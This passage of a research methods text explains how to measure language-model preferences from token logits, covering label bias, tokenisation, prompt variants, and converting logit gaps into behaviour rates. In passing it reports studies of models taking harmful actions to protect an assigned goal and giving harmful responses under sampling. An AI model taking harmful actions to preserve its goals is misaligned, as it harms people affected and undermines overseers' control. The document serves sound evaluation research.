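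Shifts like this occur in real models. In *RAMP*, Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026) asked models that take images whether an object was in a picture. They compared the logits of lower-case "yes" and "no", then repeated the comparison with the highest-scoring spelling of each word. On one question, the logit difference of TinyLLaVA-1.1B rose from 0.16 to 1.30. On another, that of Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from −0.23 to 0.16, which changed its answer from no to yes, matching the "Yes" it wrote when generating freely. Zeng and colleagues chose these examples because they were sensitive to spelling, but the changes are at least as large as the preference gap of 0.3 between the two hypothetical fine-tunes. Over 500 questions, using all the spellings raised the accuracy of two models (from 71.8% to 75.0% and from 85.2% to 86.6%) and lowered that of TinyLLaVA from 82.4% to 78.4%. Accuracy therefore doesn't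 show which list of spellings is better, even for questions with right answers.

Zeng and colleagues take the highest-scoring spelling on each side instead of adding the probabilities of all the spellings. If each side has $n$ spellings, the two methods can differ by up to $\log n$ in either direction, or 1.39 for four spellings. They nearly agree when one spelling dominates on each side. The sum seems the better default, because it is the probability that the next token is any of the listed spellings.

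Adding probabilities across the list counts a token twice if two entries share it as their first token. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) takes the first token of four spellings of each word and counts each distinct token once. Without that step, the total can exceed 1. In one test by Guo and colleagues, five options all began with the space token, and adding its probability once for each option gave a total of 4.985, compared with 0.997 when they counted the token once.

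A list can also miss forms that the model is likely to produce. Shi's list has no spellings with a leading space. This matters little if the prompt ends in a line break, but after "Answer:" the missing forms may be the likeliest ones, and Shi doesn't report how much probability the eight tokens captured. Shi also treats the eight spellings as single tokens in three models with different tokenisers. If one of the tokenisers splits "Unacceptable" into "Un" and "acceptable", the reading would include every other word that starts with "Un". Other omissions are harder to foresee, such as answers in bold type, synonyms, or a reply that opens with "It is fine to". *The One-Word Census* (2026), which counts written one-word answers, merges plurals with singulars and uses a reviewed table to merge variants such as "t-rex" and "tyrannosaurus". The table hardly changed the ranking of models in that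 study, but its effect on a new set of answers can only be found by testing.

### The checks, in order

The first check is to print the token ids of the prompt alone and of the prompt with each answer attached. The prompt's ids should be the same each time. They often differ if the prompt ends in a space, because the tokeniser merges that space with the answer when it encodes them together. Encoding the answers separately hides this. Guo and colleagues found that Mistral's options, encoded on their own, seemed to have a total probability of 0.45, but this was the probability of a space marker that they all shared. Encoded as continuations of the prompt, the options had a probability of about 0.000004.

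The printed ids also show where the two strings first differ. A researcher has to repeat this check for every tokeniser and every change to the end of the prompt. On Qwen3-4B, Guo and colleagues added a space to each of five rating options, which raised the captured probability from 0.00001 to 0.994 but made the reading useless because all five options then began with the same token.

Next, the researcher should measure the preference with and without a space before the answer, changing the prompt and the answer tokens together. If the preference gap has the same sign and about the same size both ways, the space isn't producing the result. Agreement only on which answer is more probable is weaker evidence. When Qwen3-4B answered multiple-choice questions at the start of a chat reply, the letters without a space had nearly all the probability, and those with a space had about $5\times10^{-14}$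 on half of the questions. The most probable letter was still the same in both sets 96% of the time. This supports using either set to count choices, but it doesn't show that the logit differences were similar.

The last check is to report the total probability of the listed tokens at the position being read, preferably as a median with the worst cases. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, asked models whether they would rather do a harmless task or a harmful one, and summed the probabilities of several forms of each answer letter, including one that opens bold type. Together, these forms accounted for 94% to 100% of the probability. The models favoured the harmless task on all 1,200 items, so only the size of the log-odds could distinguish one pair of tasks from another. That size would be hard to trust if most of the probability were on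 other tokens.

The listed answers sometimes have a low total probability only because the list uses the wrong spelling. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 would write "No" while giving "no" near-zero probability. Starting the reply with "The answer is" raised the median total for the listed answers from 0.00000003 to 0.595. This fixes the spelling mismatch, but it also changes the text the model is responding to.

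In other cases the model is about to do a different task from the one requested. Guo and colleagues quoted a multiple-choice question and asked models to forecast how many of 100 readers would get it right. Three Qwen3 models instead began by answering the quoted question with a letter. At that position, the scores for the permitted numbers predicted whether a reader was correct no better than chance (0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised this to 0.62.

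Even so, a ratio can still be useful when the total is low. In another test, the same models judged their own trivia answers. "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 0.00000005, but their ratio still predicted correctness well, at 0.86. When the total is low, the researcher should look at the most probable token and let the model continue from there to see what it would have written instead.

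## How prompt wording and option order change the reading

Even when we compare the right tokens, their logits depend on parts of the prompt that are irrelevant to the choice. Suppose we ask a model which button to press, list the options as "A. the red button" and "B. the blue button", and tell it to answer with a letter. The logit difference between "A" and "B" reflects both the model's preference for red and its label bias, a tendency to favour a letter or a place in the list regardless of the option there.

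Label bias can be large. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA 30B on 1,000 exam questions with the correct answers spread evenly over four letters. The model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy on the full test from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

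### Swapping the options

The usual remedy is to ask the question again with the two buttons swapped. Let $d$ be the model's preference for red in log-odds and $b$ its bias toward "A", the first option. The logit difference in favour of red is then

$$r_1=d+b\ \ \text{(red is A)},\qquad r_2=d-b\ \ \text{(red is B)}$$

which gives

$$d=\frac{r_1+r_2}{2},\qquad b=\frac{r_1-r_2}{2}$$

If the logit difference for red is +1.2 when red is option A and −0.4 when it is option B, the preference for red is half the sum, 0.4, and the bias toward A is half the difference, 0.8. Buchanan and Foster use the same correction but record A's lead over B in both orders. Those leads would be 1.2 and 0.4 here, so the preference is half their difference instead of half their sum. A researcher who mixes up the two conventions will report the bias as the preference.

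The bias may also differ between a fine-tune and its control. If both models have a preference of 0.4 but their biases are 1.1 and 0.8, measuring with only one option order would make their preferences appear to differ by 0.3. Zheng and colleagues give reason to expect such differences in bias. They found no consistent pattern of bias across models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same data, and adding five worked examples to the prompt turned LLaMA 30B's bias against C into a bias toward it.

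Researchers disagree about the direction of label bias. Zheng and colleagues attributed most of the bias to the letters, because it stayed about the same when they shuffled the letters and mostly disappeared in GPT-3.5 when they removed the letters. Buchanan and Foster found that all but one of their open models favoured the first option. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) reports a bias toward the last option in nine models. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when that answer came last. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the size of the bias as well established but its direction as unsettled, and adds that telling a model about the shuffling does not remove the bias. The swap works for a bias in either direction.

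In the example the bias is larger than the preference, so "A" is more likely in both orders. Counting choices across both orders can hide this bias. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, had nine models answer 18 dilemmas 40 times each, half the time in each order. On one dilemma Claude Opus 4.8 answered B every time in both orders, so it chose each side exactly 50% of the time, as a model with no preference would. It mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on all 18. An indifferent model would do so on about a third of the dilemmas by chance. For both models the share of such dilemmas fell to 22% when Won and colleagues used a route that let the models reason first.

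Logits contain information that these counts leave out. A model with readings of +1.2 and −0.4 in the two orders would always answer "A" at a temperature near zero, but averaging the readings still gives a preference of 0.4. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of questions on which a model gives the same letter in both orders. This share can also be calculated from token readings by counting the questions on which both orders favour the same letter.

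### Testing whether preference and bias add

The formula assumes that the bias adds to the preference in log-odds and has the same size in both orders. Two readings always yield values for $d$ and $b$, even if this assumption is wrong. If the bias toward "A" is $b_1$ when "A" is red and $b_2$ when "A" is blue, the estimated preference is off by $(b_1-b_2)/2$. This matters most when the bias is large. With a bias of 7, a 5% difference between the orders adds an error of about 0.18, nearly half of a preference of 0.4.

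One way to test for bias is to offer the same action under both labels. The model then has no preference between the options, so the reading is entirely bias, and the researcher can compare it with the bias estimated from the swap. Buchanan and Foster paired each of 170 portfolios with itself. Their scores imply an average gap between the two letters of at least 0.33 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.9 for Llama 3.1 70B and about 7 for Qwen3 14B.

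The bias between identical options may not carry over to different ones. For Qwen3 14B, one more percentage point of expected return was worth about 0.6 in logits, so a constant bias of 7 would outweigh about 11 points of return and decide many real choices. But Buchanan and Foster report that position mattered only between identical or nearly identical portfolios, so the bias probably shrinks as the options become more different. In that case, swapping the options can still give an accurate result if the bias shrinks equally in both orders, but subtracting one fixed bias from every question would not.

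Another test varies the letter and the place separately, for example by listing "B. the blue button" above "A. the red button". Suppose the preference is 0.4, the bias toward the letter "A" is 0.6 and the bias toward first place is 0.2. If all three add, the readings are:

| Red's letter | Red's place | Logit difference for red |
|---|---|---|
| A | first | 1.2 |
| A | second | 0.8 |
| B | first | 0.0 |
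| B | second | −0.4 |

If the effects of letter and place simply add, the top and bottom readings have the same total as the middle two, here 0.8. If the totals differ by much, the effects do not simply add. However, lists with letters out of order are unnatural, which may change the model's answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9% when Zheng and colleagues shuffled the option letters.

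### PriDe and later corrections

Swapping doubles the cost of a two-option question, and rotating $n$ options through every place multiplies it by $n$. Zheng and colleagues designed PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation, to avoid most of this cost. It treats the probability of each letter as a product:

$$P(\text{letter } i)\ \propto\ P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter } i)\times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option at } i)$$

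The prior is the model's bias toward a letter, independent of the option's content. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so PriDe makes the same additive assumption as the swap. It rotates the options on a small sample of questions, such as 5%, and averages each letter's log-probability over the rotations. Each option appears once under each letter, so the effect of content cancels and the prior remains. In the button example, the prior gives "A" a log-probability lead of 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69. For the remaining questions, PriDe runs the model once, in one order, and divides out the average prior.

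Across 20 models, PriDe matched or beat full rotation while using little compute, and a prior estimated on one subject worked reasonably well on others. But unlike swapping, PriDe assumes that the bias is about the same on every question, and Buchanan and Foster's results give some reason to doubt this.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared first-token readings with the answers that models went on to write. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, the two disagreed on more than half of the questions, and the written answers had less label bias than even the PriDe-corrected token readings. Correcting for bias toward certain option letters doesn't help much when the model isn't about to answer with a letter.

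Other methods estimate the prior without rotation, by averaging the model's outputs over many inputs. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that corrects only partly for the prior, dividing by this average raised to the power 0.75, and warns that the correction lowers accuracy if the true answers are very unevenly distributed. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) reports that the correction improved accuracy by 0.3 to 4.5 points on two image datasets that repeat one question with one list of options. On a dataset with varied questions, however, the estimated prior correlated at 0.83 to 0.86 with how often each answer was correct, so dividing by it removed information about which answers were likely to be correct.

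This is a serious problem for a study of preference. If red is always "A" and the model prefers red on every prompt, the average output includes that preference, so dividing it out removes what the researcher wants to measure. Rotation avoids this because red appears equally often under each letter. Researchers can also train the bias away, as in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), which uses PriDe as a baseline, but they would then be measuring a different model.

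### Letters or full text

A researcher can also drop the letters and score the text of each action. For GPT-3.5, removing the letters cut Zheng and colleagues' measure of label bias from 5.5 to 1.0 and hardly changed accuracy (67.2% against 66.7%). Accuracy usually fell for open models, which they scored by the length-normalised probability of each option's text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that predicting a letter is far simpler for a model than predicting a full answer of several tokens. Scoring the full text also brings back the problems of length and spelling, and any general tendency of the model to favour the word "red". Swapping the order of the options removes the effect of position but not this tendency.

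One intermediate design, from *ABCD* (2026), gives every option the same label and has the model write out its answer, which made results more stable than standard scoring. Another, from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), draws two random letters for each pair of items and presents the pair in both orders, so that no single letter can affect every comparison. Buchanan and Foster also tried random tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that the choice of letters matters less than the order, at least for their portfolios.

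### The chat template and the start of the reply

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers separate the user's turns from the model's. The pattern of these markers is called the chat template. Without it, a model may continue the prompt like a document instead of answering it. Each model has its own template, and *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual exam benchmark, applies it through a setting in a common evaluation program.

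The template also determines what the model is about to write at the position being read. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers models pick, reports that Qwen3-0.6B, when given its default template, assigns a probability of 0.99965 to the marker that opens a reasoning block. Comparing "A" with "B" at that position would mean comparing two tokens that together have at most 0.035% of the probability. The study closes the reasoning block inside the template and reads the next token. A researcher who wants to measure the model's choice after reasoning can instead let it finish the block and read the token that follows.

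Many researchers also write the beginning of the reply themselves, with words such as "My answer is", so that the next token has to be the answer. Without this, models differ in how they begin. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma 7B usually opened with "Answer:", which made the letter the third token. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the total probability of the four answer letters fell from 0.857 to 0.123 in one model after continued training, because the model had begun to answer in sentences. Asking the question in plain language and scoring the token after "The best course of action is option" made the letter probabilities usable again. A model fine-tuned on ordinary documents, such as the safety manuals, could easily start answering in sentences while its control does not.

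*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* compared ten wordings for a prefilled start, including "My final answer is:" and "Let's cut to the chase, the answer is:". Prefilling worked with all ten, but none was best for every model. The position of the start also matters. Buchanan and Foster put "I choose Option" at the start of the reply for open models but at the end of the user's message for closed ones, so the two groups answered slightly different prompts. When comparing fine-tunes, a researcher should use the same template and start for all of them, including any final space, and check the total probability of the listed answers in each.

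### Agreement across formats

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch et al., 2025) is the largest test of how much answers depend on question format and collection method. The study had ten models predict how particular people in the United States and Germany would answer political surveys, and collected 32 million simulated answers using eight methods. Each question came in four formats, with the options given as full text or with an index such as letters, in original or reversed order.

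Three methods are token readings, one of which starts the reply with "My answer is". Three use restricted generation, in which the model fills in a short structured record and the software blocks any invalid option. In the last two, the model replies freely and then classifies its own reply. The table gives agreement across the four formats as Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The columns are model sizes in billions of parameters.

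| Method | 1–3 | 7–8 | 32–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, valid options only | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Token after "My answer is" | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Restricted: choice only | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Restricted: reasoning, then choice | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Restricted: stated probabilities | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Open reply, classified as one option | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
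| Open reply, classified as probabilities | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

In models of 7 billion parameters or more, every restricted or open method gave more consistent results than every token reading. In the smallest models, all the methods did badly, and the 0.34 there may be too high because the averages leave out results with more than 10% invalid answers. Ahnert and colleagues advise against token readings, partly because they matched the answers of real respondents less well. That accuracy comparison does not apply to a model's own preference, which has no human answer to match, but the consistency results do, because a preference should stay the same when the list is reversed.

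Still, these results are weaker evidence against token readings than they seem. They compare raw answers without averaging over option orders, so they show that token readings need this averaging but don't show that it fails. Restricted choice is a form of constrained decoding, so it also depends on logits, and the model does no reasoning first. In the largest models, restricted choice reached 0.74, compared with 0.27 for the first token of an ordinary reply. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from where in the text the model has to choose, and a token reading inside the same structured record might do about as well.

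### Averaging over question forms

Rewording a question can matter as much as reordering its options. Kreutner and colleagues summarise results in which 50% of Llama 3.3 70B's responses were fully stable when the options were in reverse order and 66% when the question was paraphrased. For Mistral 7B the figures were 68% and 53%, and for Llama 3.1 8B only 8% and 16%.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on a single wording. The marginal action likelihood is the probability that the model chooses an action when the form of the question is itself drawn at random:

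$$P_{\text{marginal}}(a\mid x)=\sum_{z} p(z)\,P(a\mid z(x))$$

Here $z(x)$ is question $x$ in form $z$, and $p(z)$ is the weight of that form. They used three templates, called A/B, Repeat and Compare, each in two orders, and gave all six forms equal weight. They estimated each probability from 5 or 10 sampled replies because several of their 28 models did not expose token probabilities. A token reading can supply the same quantity. When a model gave no valid answer in some form, they entered 0.5, which is worth avoiding because it makes a failure to answer look like indifference.

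Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, applied this measure to 22 models, using the same six forms with ten replies per form. They then changed a detail of each dilemma, such as replacing a stranger with a relative, and subtracted the original likelihood from the new one. Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points. A preference gap between fine-tunes is calculated the same way, but it compares two models instead of two versions of a dilemma.

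Scherrer and colleagues point out that the analyst has to choose the weights, since nobody knows how often users would ask a question in each form. The choice matters only when the forms disagree. Suppose the lettered forms give a preference for red of 1.0 and the full-text forms give −0.4. Equal weights give a preference for red of 0.3, while a weight of three quarters on full text gives −0.05, a slight preference for blue.

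### How many variants to use

Testing both option orders is essential. A reasonable minimum is five paraphrases, each with letters and with full text, which makes 20 prompt variants per question. Five paraphrases will not cover every way of asking. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the number of different answers was still rising when the fifth was added. A pilot can show whether five are enough. For example, if the preference gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 across paraphrases, the standard error of the mean is 0.22 with five paraphrases, which is too large to establish a gap of 0.3, and 0.11 with 20 paraphrases.

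Some changes are too large to count as prompt variants. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) includes three worked examples in one of its five variants and a request for step-by-step reasoning in another. These are useful for auditing reliability, but measuring a choice made after reasoning is different from measuring a default preference. Adding an option can also change the model's preference between the original ones. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others, the log-odds between the original two moved by at least 2.7 on average in Gemma 4 31B.

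Adding variants of a question is no substitute for adding questions, because variants of one question tend to share its peculiarities. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, makes 54 variants of each prompt and keeps them together as one block in its significance test. A hundred questions with 20 variants each should likewise count as a hundred questions, not two thousand.

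The mean over variants should be reported with the spread, because very different patterns can produce the same mean. Scherrer and colleagues found two kinds of model that looked uncertain even on easy moral questions. Some small Google and BigScience models were uncertain in every question form. Some small OpenAI models were confident in each form but gave conflicting answers across forms, so their averages didn't describe how they tended to answer any one form. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) makes the same point about accuracy and treats a model's answers as a distribution over equivalent wordings.

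Changing the order of the answer options can change many individual answers while barely changing the average. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) measured how often a model declined to pick a side on questions about social groups. Using one fixed option order instead of all three changed the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of the questions switched between picking a side and declining when only the order changed.

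When comparing fine-tunes, the researcher should measure how much the preference gap varies across prompt variants. Subtracting the control's reading from the fine-tune's within each variant gives the gap and cancels any wording effect that the two models share. The researcher should then report the mean gap, its standard deviation and the number of variants in which it changes sign. A mean gap of 0.3 is far more convincing if the variants range from 0.2 to 0.4 than if they range from −0.5 to 1.1.

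## How a logit difference converts into a rate of behaviour

Someone who reads a logit difference of 1.1 between "red" and "blue" usually wants to know how often the model would press each button. If the model has to write one of the two words, the conversion takes one line. Let $d$ be the logit difference in favour of red and $\tau$ the temperature:

$$P(\text{red}\mid\text{red or blue})=\frac{e^{u_{\text{red}}/\tau}}{e^{u_{\text{red}}/\tau}+e^{u_{\text{blue}}/\tau}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/\tau}}=\sigma(d/\tau)$$

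Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, a difference of 0 gives 50%, 1.1 gives 75% and −1.1 gives 25%. A model that generates freely can also take neither option, so the result is one option's share of the two, not yet a rate of behaviour.

### The same shift from different starting points

The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so the effect of a shift depends on the starting rate. At temperature 1:

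| Rate before | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 10% | 11.9% | 23% | 45% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.68% | 1.8% |

At low rates, a shift of $d$ multiplies the rate by about $e^d$. A shift of 0.2 therefore makes a rare action about 22% more frequent. This is a tiny change in percentage points, but it may still matter if enough people use the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output would average one such output a day at a million queries a day.

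Lowering the temperature makes the curve steeper, and at temperature zero (greedy decoding) it becomes a step. If training moves the logit difference from −0.1 to +0.1, every greedy response to that prompt changes from blue to red, while at temperature 1 the share of red rises only from 47.5% to 52.5%.

A much larger shift can also leave every greedy answer unchanged if the log-odds don't cross zero. In Shi's steering experiment, the log-odds moved by 2.61 on average across ten questions about the consequences of an action, but none of the ten answers changed. Shi suggests that the model was already too confident in those answers for the shift to change them. The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising given the arithmetic.

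Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because pushing each prompt's probability toward 0 or 1 can change the average. If a model's probabilities of answering "true" are spread evenly across prompts between one third and 1, it answers "true" 67% of the time at temperature 1. Greedy decoding raises this to 75%, since three quarters of that range lies above one half.

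Greedy decoding also hides rare behaviour. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them under greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1. A request counts towards the 74.0% even if only one of its 10,000 responses was harmful, so the figure is not a rate of harmful responses. But it shows that a harmless greedy response is little evidence that the probability of a harmful one is zero.

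### Getting as far as the choice

A token reading after "press the" starts from words that the researcher supplied. A model acting freely has to write them itself, so the chance that it presses red is the probability of "press the" times the probability of "red" after it (if "button" is all but certain to follow). Suppose fine-tuning changes these probabilities as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
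|---|---|---|
| Probability of "press the" | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "red" after "press the" | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Probability of "blue" after "press the" | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Logit difference, red minus blue | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Chance of pressing red | 1.4% | 12% |
| Chance of pressing blue | 0.6% | 8% |

After training, the logit difference is half as large, but the model presses red more than eight times as often. Training made the model much more likely to press something, and less likely to choose red when it does. The log-probability of the prefix rises by 2.30, while the log-probability of "red" after that prefix falls by 0.15. A researcher who treated the logit difference as the model's tendency to press red would wrongly conclude that the tendency had fallen.

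The rate depends on each string's full log-probability, including the shared prefix. Subtracting one string's log-probability from the other's cancels the prefix, so the difference doesn't give the rate even when the researcher scores the whole strings. At a temperature other than 1, the researcher also has to apply the temperature at every token before multiplying the token probabilities, because the softmax denominators no longer cancel.

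*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* applies the same product to whole runs of an agent. In its scenarios, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct can preserve its assigned goal only by taking a harmful action. The rate of harmful action is the probability that a run ends in either the harmful action or a refusal, multiplied by the harmful share of those runs. In a simulated mailbox where the model had to find the relevant facts for itself, the harmful rate was 2.8% over 1,880 runs. In 84% of the runs, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused. About 18% of the remaining runs were harmful, and the others were refusals. These figures depend on a judge model, whose labels matched a human check on 25 of 30 runs. A later fine-tune that was better at finding the facts could have a harmful rate several times higher, even if it chose between the harmful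 action and refusal in the same way.

### What the two tokens leave out

Before training, the model in the button example pressed neither red nor blue 98% of the time. Converting a logit difference to a probability with $\sigma$ assigns zero probability to all of those other outcomes.

Some responses outside the scored answers are refusals, and others are different actions, such as asking the user a question or pulling a lever. The total probability of the scored answers shows how much probability is missing at the token being read. But *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) warns that some services list only the most probable tokens, and that a label missing from the list still has a nonzero probability.

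*Beyond Patching* (2026) reports a probability difference alongside the logit difference, partly because the scored tokens' total probability can vary between prompts. If red and blue have probabilities of 60% and 20% in one prompt and 0.06% and 0.02% in another, the logit difference is the same, but the probability difference drops from 40 percentage points to 0.04. The probability difference accounts for a low total probability at the differentiating token, but not for an improbable prefix unless the researcher also multiplies it by the prefix's probability.

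The logit difference between two options can also change when the probability of one of them stays the same. Suppose that after "press the", the probability of "red" stays at 30%, while "blue" falls from 30% to 10% because the model now writes "green" more often. The logit difference between red and blue rises from 0 to 1.1, and red's share of the two goes from 50% to 75%, but the model presses red as often as before.

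*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports a large effect of this kind on multiple-choice tests. On one science test, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options reduced that share to 40%. The paper attributes the drop to the wrong options, whose probabilities also vary. Scoring only whether the right answer was the top choice weakened the correlation further.

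Other wordings are harder to deal with. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wanted the probability that a model gives instructions for making a dangerous substance, and used three measures:

- The probability of one exact sentence of instructions takes a single forward pass, but misses the same sentence with its ingredients in the other order.
- The probability of the key word in that sentence, given the words before it, is just as cheap and usually higher. It assumes that somebody has already written the start of the reply for the model.
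- The share of sampled replies that contain the key word anywhere is closest to what they wanted to know, and by far the most expensive.

A token reading of the red button is the second of these measures. Adding up the probabilities of every wording would give the third, but there are too many wordings. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that GPT-2, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, can write about $10^{47}$ different ten-token strings. Adding up a handful of likely wordings is still worthwhile when the action is a fixed command. When the model can describe the action in many different ways, estimating the third measure requires sampling.

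Reasoning before the choice causes the same trouble. If the model would write some reasoning $r$ first, its rate of choosing red is an average over everything it might have written:

$$P(\text{red})=\sum_{r}P(r)\,P(\text{red}\mid r)$$

Suppose the logits give red a probability of 70% when the model answers without reasoning. If 30% of the model's reasoning texts favour red, and the model follows its reasoning 99% of the time, it will actually choose red about 30% of the time, which can't be inferred from the first measurement. Experiments are needed to find out how often real models diverge like this. A researcher can sample several reasoning texts, measure the probability of red after each and average the results. But this removes only the randomness in the last word, which is small if the reasoning has already determined the choice.

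### Averaging logits or averaging probabilities

Most studies average over prompts. Because the curve that converts logit differences to probabilities is not straight, averaging before converting can give a different result from converting first. For example, logit differences of +6 and −2 on two prompts average to 2, which converts to 88%. Converted separately, they give 99.8% and 11.9%, which average to 56%. If users send the two prompts equally often, this second figure is the rate at which the model chooses red.

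The average logit difference and the mean probability can move in opposite directions. Suppose training raises the logit difference on one prompt from 6 to 9 and lowers it on another from 0 to −1. The average logit difference rises from 3 to 4, while the mean probability of red falls from 75% to 63%. The first prompt was already almost certain to give red, so a user would not notice the effect of its gain of 3.

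This is likely to matter in practice, since measured probabilities are often near 0 or 1. Of the 252 conflicts between a goal and a harm in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, 62 had a probability of the harmful choice near 0 and 135 had one near 1. With data like these, the average logit difference depends heavily on how large the differences are for those prompts.

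Both averages are valid, but for different purposes. Averaging logits removes label bias, because the bias roughly adds to the preference in log-odds. Suppose the model has a preference for red of 0.4 and a bias of 7 toward the first option. The two option orders give +7.4 and −6.6, which average to 0.4, or a 60% probability of red. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 50%, because the model almost always picks whichever option comes first. The 60% is useful for studying the preference underneath the bias, and the 50% for predicting what this model will do when the order varies.

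When the probability of reaching the prefix matters too, it has to be multiplied by the share of red for each prompt before averaging across prompts. Suppose the model reaches "press the" with probability 0.02 on one prompt and then picks red 90% of the time. On another prompt, it reaches "press the" with probability 0.5 and then picks red 20% of the time. The rates of pressing red are 1.8% and 10%, with a mean of 5.9%. Multiplying the average prefix probability by the average share of red gives 14.3%, more than twice the correct figure.

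### How many responses counting takes

With so much missing from a token reading, it may seem better just to count. The problem is the number of responses. For one prompt and independent responses, Miller's formula for the number needed from each model reduces to

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the first bracket squared is 7.85. Telling 50% from 55% then takes about 1,560 responses per model. The same shift of 0.2 in log-odds costs far more at lower rates:

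| Rate in one model | Rate in the other | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 10% | 11.9% | 4,000 |
| 1% | 1.2% | 36,000 |
| 0.25% | 0.31% | 143,000 |

Near an even split, detecting a logit shift of $d$ takes about $63/d^2$ sampled responses per model, so halving the shift quadruples the number needed. A shift of 0.1 needs around 6,300. A token reading takes one forward pass per prompt and model in each case.

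Seeing a rare action even once also takes many responses. The chance of at least one occurrence in $n$ responses is $1-(1-p)^n$, which reaches 95% at about $n=3/p$. For an action with a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 3,000 responses, and one sighting still gives only a rough estimate of the rate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that when the rate is well below $1/n$, the count is almost always zero and can't distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. To get good resolution, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) set a minimum of 16,384 samples per problem for each model and used about 500 million in total on one maths test.

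*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports this problem in actual fine-tunes. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write programs that compare secret codes without leaking information through their running time, and counted how often it wrote an ordinary equality test instead. Two thousand responses from each model typically contained no failures, which only caps the rate at about 0.15% and can't show whether training helped. Distinguishing the fine-tune's failure rate from the base model's took a few hundred thousand responses.

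Reichherzer and colleagues' less resource-intensive method combines logits with sampling. At each token, they take the difference between the base model's log-probabilities and the fine-tune's, and push the base model further in that direction until failures are common. They label about 1,000 responses from this modified model, then use the token probabilities of the failures to estimate how fast the rate falls as the push is reduced back to the original models. The method reached rates of about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. It uses the probabilities of whole responses, not of one differentiating token. They also point out that even when the log-odds between tokens change linearly, the log of the behaviour's rate generally does not. A measured shift at one token therefore can't simply be extrapolated to a rate.

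With many prompts, the advantage of reading logits is smaller, because it removes only the randomness within each prompt. In one of Miller's examples, a model's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and reading those probabilities cuts the variance of the average by two thirds compared with sampling one answer per question. Counting sampled answers can match that precision with three times as many questions. Neither method, however precise, shows whether a gap between two fine-tunes is larger than the variation between training runs.

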